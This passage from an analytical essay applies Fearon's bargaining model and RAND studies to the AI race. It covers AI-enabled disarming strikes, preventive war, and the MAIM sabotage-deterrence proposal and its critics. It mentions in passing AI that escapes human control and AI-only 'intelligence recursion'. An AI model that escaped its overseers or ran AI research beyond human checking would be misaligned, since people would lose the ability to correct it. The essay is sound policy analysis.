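An attacker might instead try to stop the rival from ordering a reply. Fearon expects rivals to respond by cutting their command systems off from outside networks and checking orders against random codes printed on paper. The effects of a cyberattack on communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered. Pimpale agrees that an attacker probably couldn't hack the warning systems outright. But he thinks AI that is good at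 finding software flaws, such as Anthropic's Mythos model, could help confuse or delay them, and his plan needs only a few minutes of delay. Fearon adds that cyber weapons should make attackers nervous too, since they can't be sure that nobody has broken into their own systems.

### Stopping what survives

Good missile defences would let an attacker miss some of its targets. Pimpale calls them "what makes the whole scheme viable" but admits that existing ones fall far short. By his figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting an incoming warhead. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have a 63% chance of stopping them all. A single surviving submarine might launch 200. The United States would need ten interceptors per warhead, or 2,000 in all, for a better than 90% chance of stopping all 200, even if the submarine released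 no decoys.

Pimpale proposes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, and he sees Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is developing, as a step towards this. Missile defence has long been at a disadvantage because interceptors cost more than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage.

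Pimpale's evidence does not support the 90% price cut he expects. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work another 21% to 22%. If AI eliminated both, costs would fall by 49% to 69%. The rest would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that parts would also get cheaper, because much of their price covers engineering. Some satellite instruments, for example, cost over $100,000 although their components may cost only a few thousand. His argument is plausible for specialised parts made in small numbers, but it does not show that whole weapons would become ten times cheaper.

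A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons by means that a missile shield would not stop. Fearon mentions small bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities and underwater drones released near its ports. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Ukraine showed in 2025 that smuggling is realistic too, when it secretly moved drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. Bombers were among the targets, however, so the same method could also help an attacker. These alternatives would restore deterrence, but a bomb hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands or provoke a war if discovered.

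### Whether the defender would have time

Fearon and Pimpale differ most over whether the weaker state could respond in time. Fearon assumes it would notice the danger and take countermeasures. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead in AI could be ready to disarm its rival in two to five years, and could counter new defences faster than the rival could build them. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, agrees that very sudden progress in AI could change the situation, but she stresses how uncertain this is.

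Pimpale only partly addresses a weakness in his plan. It works best as a surprise, while the rival's trucks are in their garrisons, but it depends on huge fleets of satellites and interceptors, which the rival could watch being launched. He suggests that an attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as data centres, but 100,000 interceptors would be much harder to disguise. A rival that saw them would probably put more submarines to sea, disperse its trucks, and build tunnels and decoys, which Pimpale says it could do fairly quickly. It might also attack the satellites. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, lists such attacks among the ways to protect mobile missiles.

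A reliable disarming strike on the United States or Russia therefore looks unlikely as long as they keep several kinds of nuclear weapon and have years to adapt. Smaller arsenals are more exposed. Britain relies entirely on submarines and may have only one at sea, so an attacker with a 95% chance of finding and sinking each submarine would have the same chance of destroying the whole force on patrol. Lieber and Press also expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to protect their weapons.

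### Acting on a false belief

A government that wrongly believes a rival can disarm it may still act dangerously, and Mueller makes the same point about beliefs in general. Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to calmly plan a first strike, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that a system for tracking missile launchers could cause instability if rivals merely believed it worked, and that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. Geist told the World Economic Forum (2018) that people who expect to lose if they hesitate could have "itchier trigger fingers".

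The mildest response is to disperse forces by sending submarines out of port and missile trucks out of their garrisons. This makes a first strike harder because the rival has more to find, but in a crisis it can look like preparation for war. The rival may then decide it has to attack before the dispersal is complete.

Another response is to let more people order a launch, so that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet government feared such an attack and considered a system that would launch its remaining missiles automatically. According to Geist and Lohn, it chose a version called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field but always leave the decision to a human. Delegation makes an attack on the leadership less useful, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake.

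A further step would be to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, which Rendall and colleagues suggest might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. AI Frontiers calls this very unlikely because leaders do not want to give up the most important decision they could make. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear war. But the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that governments have no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop" and no way to hold each other to one. Some definitions would be met even if the human had only three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation.

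The most dangerous response is to fire early. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, an alarm should raise their estimate to only about 9%, and they will probably wait. If they think the rival can disarm them and put the chance at one in ten, the same alarm should raise it to about 92%. In 1983 a Soviet satellite mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. An officer convinced that the United States could destroy the Soviet arsenal might have judged differently.

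Leaders may also have less time to verify an attack and decide how to respond. AI Frontiers reports that they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes, but that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could reduce this to less than ten.

Russia and China already seem to be moving towards launch on warning. In 2024 President Putin announced that Russia might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information that a massive air or space attack was crossing its border. A Chinese military document says that China could launch before enemy warheads arrive. The Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. AI is not the main reason for these changes, since both countries have worried for years about American precision weapons and missile defences. But that worry makes it easier for them to believe that AI will make a disarming strike possible.

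The United States has historically preferred to wait until a nuclear explosion has confirmed an attack before launching its land-based missiles. It can wait because it trusts its submarines to survive. If its leaders came to believe that a rival could find those submarines, they would have a strong reason to stop waiting, even if they were wrong.

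## Why a foreseen shift in power can provoke a preventive attack

A government may go to war because it has judged the future correctly. This differs from launching missiles early in the mistaken belief that a rival can destroy them. Suppose two states agree that one of them will soon be much stronger and that nothing will then stop it from using its strength. The other may do better to fight now, while it still has a fair chance. This is the commitment problem, one of the two main reasons Fearon gives in his 1995 paper for wars between rational states.

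Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders saw that Russia's army was growing, and they feared what would follow even if Russia never attacked. A stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans, and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, with its large Slav population, might not survive that. Russia had good reason to promise restraint, since it didn't want a war while still relatively weak. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a somewhat more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have adopted one. Fearon thinks the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

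### The declining state's choice

Fearon's model repeats the earlier bargain over a territory forever. In each period, state A demands a share of a prize worth 1, and state B either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize in every period from then on. Both states care somewhat less about the future than the present, so they value a gain in the next period at δ times what it would be worth now. A's chance of winning a war is *p1* in the first period and rises to *p2* in the second, where it stays. Both states know all of this.

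From the second period on, A will demand as much as B will give up without fighting, which is

*x2* = *p2* + *cB*(1 − δ).

A cannot credibly promise to demand less. The most it can do to keep the peace is to take nothing in the first period, so peace is worth at most

1 + δ(1 − *x2*)/(1 − δ)

to B. If B fights at once, it can expect

(1 − *p1*)/(1 − δ) − *cB*.

B attacks if the second amount is larger. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and putting in the value of *x2* gives

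1 − *p1* − *cB*(1 − δ) > 1 − δ*p2* − δ*cB*(1 − δ),

which rearranges to Fearon's condition for a preventive attack:

δ*p2* − *p1* > *cB*(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, so that having the whole prize forever is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and a war would cost each side 0.5. If B fights now, its even chance of getting 10 is worth 5, or 4.5 after the cost of the war. If B keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in the first period. After that, A will demand 0.95 of the prize, leaving B with 0.05 a period, which is worth 0.45 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.45 to B, less than the 4.5 it expects from fighting now, so B attacks.

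A permanent equal division would have given each state 5 instead of 4.5. But even if A agreed to one, it could raise its share from 0.5 to 0.95 as soon as it grew stronger. B would have to accept, because fighting then would leave B no better off than giving in.

B stays at peace if war is costlier. At a cost of 5, fighting now is worth nothing to B, while a full concession in the first period is worth 1. Fearon's formula seems to give the opposite result, since 0.31 is still more than 0.05, but it assumes that A's later demand is no more than the whole prize. At this cost the demand would be 1.4 times the prize, which is more than A can take, so the value of fighting has to be compared directly with the value of the concession. In this example B attacks only if war would cost it less than 4, or 40% of what the prize is worth over all time.

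A nuclear war would cost far more than that, but the model assumes that the worst B can suffer in peacetime is getting nothing. Suppose A would also do B harm worth 3 if it became dominant, whether by growing stronger or by winning the war. Conceding is then worth −2 to B, while attacking is worth −1.5 because A has only an even chance of winning. B now attacks even though the war costs it 5. A state that fears for its survival is much harder to deter than one that fears only for its share of some prize.

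Fearon's conclusions from the model differ from the usual view of preventive war. The two states agree completely about their relative power, so Blainey's explanation that wars begin when states disagree about it does not apply. Each state knows the other's motives, and neither enjoys conquest. B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects A to attack it. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil, even though it would not have invaded. Similarly, a Chinese government that expected the United States to build superintelligence could fear having to accept American terms on Taiwan, on trade or on how it governed China, even if it did not fear an invasion.

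### Sudden and gradual shifts

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In the example, A can prevent an attack by making concessions to B if A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.56, but not if it rises much further in one period. If the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 took place in eight steps of 0.05, B would not attack at any of them. At each step, A would still have most of its strength ahead of it and could concede enough in the meantime to make waiting worthwhile for B. If nearly all of the change came at once, A would not have time to make those concessions.

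This is why the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, worries people who study preventive war. It also complicates Kreps's argument, in her volume with colleagues, that a faster and more open race might be more stable than a slow one. She thinks the danger lies in a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and that a quick, visible race would give both the same expectations. That would help prevent wars that come from misjudgment. But if both sides expected one of them to leap ahead suddenly, the other would have a reason to attack. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

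B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit itself to fighting any increased demand in the second period, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no need to attack in the first period. But once A made the demand, B would rather give in. Nuclear weapons may partly solve this problem for the weaker state, because any clash would then carry the risk of escalation that Schelling described. A state that expects its nuclear forces to survive its rival's rise therefore has much less to fear from that rise.

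History suggests that foreseen decline is a common motive for war but is rarely enough by itself to cause one. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. He thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a war that also had other causes, such as their misjudgment of what Russia would do.

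### What a state would have to believe about a rival's AI

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race to build it usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous, partly because it makes war between great powers more likely. A rival that shares these beliefs has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds.

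The argument that a foreseen shift in power can provoke a preventive attack is a good reply to anyone who says both that the winner of the AI race will rule the world and that racing is safe. It is less convincing as a prediction that an attack would follow. A state that puts survival first also has to survive the war it starts, and attacking a nuclear power puts its survival at risk. The argument also holds only if the rival shares the beliefs about superintelligence of the people who want to race.

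Before attacking a rival's AI project, a government would have to believe that the rival's coming advantage was real, near and decisive, that an attack would remove that advantage, and that the government could bear the retaliation. Rendall and colleagues find reasons to expect such an attack and reasons not to.

If policymakers don't believe in superintelligence, as expected, a preventive war is less likely, but governments will also be unprepared for losing control of AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers two views of what China would believe. The first is that American AI projects probably can't keep out China's capable spies, so Chinese leaders should have a fairly good idea of whether American superintelligence would leave them powerless. The second is that more of China's influential figures than America's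 seem to doubt that the current kind of AI, based on large language models, will ever become superintelligent. If they are wrong and don't change their minds, China might see the danger too late to act on it, even with good intelligence about American laboratories.

The motive to attack also depends on how soon the other side is expected to gain its advantage. If the advantage seems twenty years away, a government has good reason to wait, since it may catch up or discover that there was nothing to fear. If the advantage is a few weeks away, there may be no time to prepare an attack. The motive is strongest between these extremes. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's leading AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, because that would remove much of the doubt about whether the danger was real and when it would arrive.

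A lead is decisive only if it lasts and overcomes the other side's nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A state that expects to steal its rival's best model within six months has little reason to bomb the laboratory building it. A nuclear power whose leaders believe Fearon's case against disarming strikes has another reason to hold back.

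An attack also might not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. A state could bomb its rival's data centres, but the rival would still have its engineers and probably copies of its models elsewhere, so the attack might only delay it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and within nine months they were bombing Iran again. The second campaign had other aims too, but the two governments would have had less reason for it if they had thought the first had ended the nuclear danger from Iran.

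Delay is worth much less than victory. Suppose that in the earlier example B sabotages A's project and postpones the shift in power by two periods. B keeps half the prize in each of the first three periods, then gets the 0.05 a period it would have received anyway. This gains B only about 0.27 compared with accepting a full concession in the first period, so sabotage is worthwhile only if B's losses from it, including from A's retaliation, are smaller than that. A war that settled the matter permanently was worth fighting for losses of up to 4. Sabotage makes more sense for a state that is close behind its rival and could use the delay to overtake it.

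The risk of retaliation is probably the greatest obstacle to a preventive attack. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, such as training a computer program. Well-known preventive strikes on nuclear programmes have hit countries without nuclear weapons, including Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

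Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The Cuban precedent only partly supports this, because Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike and kept looking for a settlement. A government alarmed by a rival's AI might also try a measure short of an attack first.

A state that attacks preventively has to hold an odd pair of beliefs, that its nuclear weapons will deter the worst retaliation today but won't protect it from a superintelligent rival in a few years. It would have no need to attack if it expected the weapons to keep protecting it, and attacking would be very reckless if it already doubted them. A state could consistently hold both beliefs if, for example, it thought AI would make submarines easy to find by 2030 but not before, though that is a more specific view than a general fear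 of AI.

These beliefs must also all be true together, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 30% chance of gaining dominance, and that an attack would have a 40% chance of preventing this. An attack then lowers the risk of domination by 12 percentage points. If the government thinks nuclear war would be as bad as domination, it will attack only if doing so raises the risk of nuclear war by less than 12 points. If its spies then report an intelligence explosion and it raises its estimate of the rival's chance of dominance from 30% to 90%, it will accept an added risk of up to 36 points, even though neither side's weapons have changed.

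A state could also launch a preventive attack outside its rival's territory. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Taiwan also resembles a case Fearon treats separately, in which two states dispute something that is itself a source of power. His example is the small islands that Finland refused to give the Soviet Union in 1939. He notes that such a dispute causes war only when even the smallest possible concession would sharply change the balance of power. Two states cannot easily divide control of the island where the chip factories stand, though they could divide a supply of chips almost as finely as they liked.

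### Attacking to stay ahead

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that push states towards preventive war and consider how they would apply to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. It finds a preventive attack relatively more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent a rival from gaining one, although most writers picture the state that is losing the race as the attacker.

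Fearon's model helps explain why this might be so. A state that alone has AGI is the declining power, because its advantage will shrink once its rival has AGI too. Suppose its chance of winning a war is now 0.9 and will fall to 0.5. With the same discount factor as before, it gains by attacking if war costs it less than 8, twice the limit for the state whose chance was about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The shift in power is equally large in both cases, but the state with the monopoly is much more likely to win. It also knows that AGI is possible, because it already has it.

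The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 is a close parallel. Some Americans called for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build its own bombs, but President Truman never ordered an attack. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Preventive war would be harder still for a state with an AGI monopoly, because China and the United States can each already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Such a state might prefer to use its AGI to stay ahead, or to damage its rival's project in ways that are hard to trace.

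The judgement that war is improbable depends partly on what leaders believe. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) argues that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain to leaders how much AI may change the world, which may frighten them into attacking, or they can say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the usual answer, that leaders should always know more, is open to challenge.

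Telling leaders little about the danger would not be safe either. A leader who learns of it only when it is months away faces a sudden shift in power, with no time to arrange concessions or prepare for an AI that escapes human control.

### Promises of restraint and early attempts to test them

If both sides fear a leap in power, they might agree to hold back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models this choice. Each state in the model first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it complies with an agreement, races openly or cheats in secret. The paper finds that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater would suffer the disaster too, but that only a good chance of being caught stops a state from cheating simply to get to AGI first.

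Detection also deters cheating less as AGI seems to get closer. Suppose a state gains 5 by cheating, and its rival can then make it lose 1 in every year that remains before AGI arrives. Cheating leaves the state 5 worse off if ten years remain, but 2 better off if three remain. An agreement may therefore break down just when both sides need it most, because both have correctly predicted when AGI will arrive. One proposed remedy is to add rewards and penalties that would apply after AGI arrives, but these have a commitment problem of their own, because a state that dominated its rival could refuse to honor them.

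RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a bleaker position. It first models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the two states end up sabotaging each other. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry more unstable.

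Fearon's 1995 paper suggests why repetition makes things worse, even though players who meet again can usually punish a cheat. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again doesn't deter them, because a man shot dead can't retaliate. The threat of later punishment would be equally ineffective if AGI could end a rival's power for good.

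An advantage from striking first also shrinks the range of deals that can keep the peace. In Fearon's version, no deal is safe when attacking rather than defending raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time, A's chance is 0.8 if it attacks and 0.2 if it defends, so peace is secure only if the combined costs are at least 0.6. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason in this extreme way. European governments in 1914 thought striking first was a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages more often make other causes of war harder to manage.

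Models like these show what follows from their assumptions, and no state has yet faced the choice they describe. RAND has therefore begun to study the question by having people play a game called Breakwater. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the designers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how players' beliefs about the speed and direction of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. The team describes its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. A game can reveal moves and reactions that a model leaves out, but it can't show how likely a war is, because the players lose nothing if their countries are destroyed.

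### Deny, punish or reassure

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes the reality of AGI from leaders' perception of it. The same distinction applies to shifts in power. A government may fear a shift that will never happen, or fail to notice one that is about to. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger argue that talk of a winner-takes-all race makes these misperceptions worse. Frelinger says that because the competition is about expectations, countries behave unpredictably and develop "self-induced fears" about what AGI will do.

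Better information may remove a rival's mistaken fear, but it will confirm a justified one. To prevent an attack in that case, the leading state has to change the conditions that justify the fear.

Mueller's three levers (denial, punishment and reassurance) each correspond to a number in the example where preventive war cost the declining state only 0.5. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held constant, to prevent the attack.

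| Approach | What it changes | In the example | Needed to prevent the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | The attacker's chance of winning now | 50% | Below about 20% |
| Punish | The attacker's cost of war | 0.5 | Above 4 |
| Reassure | The rising state's later chance of winning | 90% | About 56% or less |

Besides hardening and hiding its facilities, a state can deny an attacker success by being able to recover quickly. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build on this idea. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A rival has less reason to sabotage an industry that can survive the attempt, and a country that can cope with whatever AGI its rival builds has less reason to launch a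 preventive attack.

Hiding facilities makes them harder to attack but, unlike hardening them, leaves the rival to guess what is inside, and a frightened government may guess the worst. A larger number of data centres in known places would be just as hard to destroy and easier to watch, although the rival would also see the leader's computing power growing.

The threat of punishment can work well against a large, open attack, such as a missile strike on a data centre, because there would be little doubt about who was responsible. But a hostile state could plant malicious code, murder a leading scientist or pay an employee to damage equipment, and the victim might never be sure who did it. Even if it were sure, a threat of nuclear retaliation for a damaged computer network would be hard to believe. Some writers propose threats of sabotage as the basis of a lasting balance between AI powers,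 and that balance would depend on the same doubts about who did what.

The leading state might reassure its rival through openness or by sharing technology. In Fearon's model, the rising state has a selfish reason to do this. In the example, A can expect 4.5 from the war that B would start. If A limited its future strength so that its chance of winning rose only to 56%, B would not attack, and A could expect about 5.5. European states once had a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, so that they would have less reason to attack it.

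To avert a preventive attack, a leading state could offer its rival AI models or processors and agree to hold back. It can never take back a copy of a model, which makes the gift more credible than a promise. But the model will soon be out of date, and the leader may secretly have a better one. Processors last longer and are easier to count, but the supplier can reduce their value by cutting off further supplies or spare parts. The rival would also need some way to see that the leader was holding back before the leap in power came.

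## Proposals for an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction

A state that doesn't trust its rival to hold back might use threats to try to force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed making such threats the basis of peace between AI powers. Its three American authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay, Mazarr describes MAIM as the linchpin of a wider plan that also includes keeping dangerous AI from spreading and staying competitive.

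### The threat and its steps

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a government whose rival is racing to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control, it could use its AI to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, the AI could endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies. The government is in danger either way, so it will sabotage the project before the rival succeeds. Each state expects its rivals to think this way, so it has less reason to race.

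The sabotage would come in steps, after spies had found out what to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether the milder measures are enough.

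Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether MAIM was a forecast of what states will do or advice on what they should do. A commenter defending MAIM under their essay replied that it is both. In the commenter's view, states can already spy on and cripple large AI projects, because these need huge numbers of processors in one place, and states should agree to keep their projects vulnerable as the technology changes. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, likewise hold that a minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

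The forecast is hard to check. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet observe states using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress. Perhaps no project had come close enough to superintelligence to alarm anyone, or any sabotage had stayed secret, or governments do not think the way MAIM assumes.

The threat works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time, agree on what makes it dangerous and have the means to disable it. They must also be willing to attack and able to keep the resulting fight from growing into a general war. Critics have challenged each of these premises.

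### Seeing a dangerous project

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to see the other's progress well enough. Arnold worries that American spies might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing ahead. They might also miss a powerful new model design until China already had superintelligence. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this critique and his reply.

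Arnold thinks new algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data, which satellites cannot photograph, may matter as much as chips and data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model built with much less money and equipment than American companies used for their best models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

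The two countries may also differ in how well they can observe each other's AI work. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, and Arnold calls their security shockingly lax. He thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. If he is right, Beijing could judge better than Washington when to carry out a threat.

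Closer spying could bring its own dangers. A spy who can report on a laboratory's progress can usually steal its methods too, so the victim can't tell whether the rival wants to monitor the race or win it. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false reports that its AI is less capable than it is.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to verify where chips are and to let AI-assisted inspectors into data centres. MIRI finds this circular because a state would use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect, but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with ordinary espionage and sabotage and develop verification from there, which might solve this problem if there is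 enough time.

Giving up MAIM would not improve anyone's intelligence, but a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects may act on a false report that another government would only investigate. Poor intelligence therefore does more harm under MAIM, unless frightened governments would attack even without such a promise. Hendrycks and Khoja believe they would.

### Agreeing on a red line

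A red line is an act that a state has said it will not tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line against "intelligence recursion", which they define as AI research and development carried out entirely by AI systems. They distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people.

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach this line in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Suppose AI does 30% of a laboratory's research this year, 50% next year and 80% the year after, with people checking less of it each year. A rival would struggle to say in which month the research became autonomous, and the laboratory could always keep a few people involved.

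MIRI thinks the line comes too late in any case. AI that can write software by itself is an ordinary commercial product but is also close to AI that can improve AI. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when the company building it often can't predict how good it will be at a task and can make it much more capable after its main training is over.

Whether a state could stop a recursion in time depends largely on how long the recursion would take. Abecassis thinks it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. These are forecasts, since nobody has observed a recursion. If spies needed four weeks to detect one, leaders two weeks to decide and saboteurs four weeks to prepare, the response would take ten weeks, which is fast enough to stop a six-month recursion but not a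 six-week one.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that tell people to act "reasonably" without defining the word. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some terms, such as "AGI", would be too vague to deter anyone.

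The power grid is a weak comparison, because a state gives up almost nothing by staying far from that line and not attacking the grid. An AI company that stayed equally far from an intelligence recursion would have to stop using AI in its research, and its competitors would overtake it. All AI companies therefore have a reason to work close to the line, which makes its vagueness much more dangerous.

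MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of enough of them in one place to train frontier models. Other states could watch these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But the world would also have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI, so to accept this, both governments would have to fear the technology much more than they do now. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines like these, which they think better verification would make possible.

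### Disabling the project

Hendrycks and Khoja see modern AI projects as easy targets. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself against these threats, but doing so would slow it down in the race.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. Cyberattacks have difficulty causing thorough physical damage. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium programme, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. AI processors come in different designs and belong to different companies, and an operator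 who noticed an attack spreading could switch off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere.

Missiles would do more damage, but there are many targets. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Abecassis has watched players try sabotage in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any game. RAND's model of the race as a prisoner's dilemma gives much the same result, with the two states sabotaging each other. Abecassis admits that the sample is small, and the games' designers had to guess how well sabotage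 would work.

The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that stealing a model is also a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. The thief doesn't have to destroy anything, but the laboratory it was stolen from may build a better model.

### What it would take to deter a race

Even reliable sabotage might not deter a state. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr point out that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. The state may therefore keep going and hope for the best.

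Suppose superintelligence is worth *V* to the state that builds it, the attempt costs *I*, and there is a probability *m* that a rival stops it. If the rival does no other damage, the attempt yields

(1 − *m*)*V* − *I*

on average. Let *V* be 100 and *I* be 10, and let giving up be worth nothing. The state gives up only if *m* is above 90%. To stop the project, the rival has to notice it in time, decide to attack and succeed. If the chance of each is 80%, *m* is only about 51%. Each would have to be about 97% to bring *m* above 90%.

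A rival could strengthen the threat by adding punishment. If it also did damage worth 50, for example by attacking power stations, the state would give up once *m* was above 60%. MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on such punishment, and that punishment is more likely than denial to lead to a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to direct the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that the rival can still gain from developing AI in safer ways. If the safer way is worth 40 to the rival, it is the better choice once *m* is above 50%, so the 51% in the example is just enough.

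But the state has to believe that its rivals will leave the safer project alone. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that they will sabotage the safer project too, it is worth only 32, while racing is still worth about 39. This is Schelling's point about assurance. Suspicious governments with poor information would find it hard to give such an assurance.

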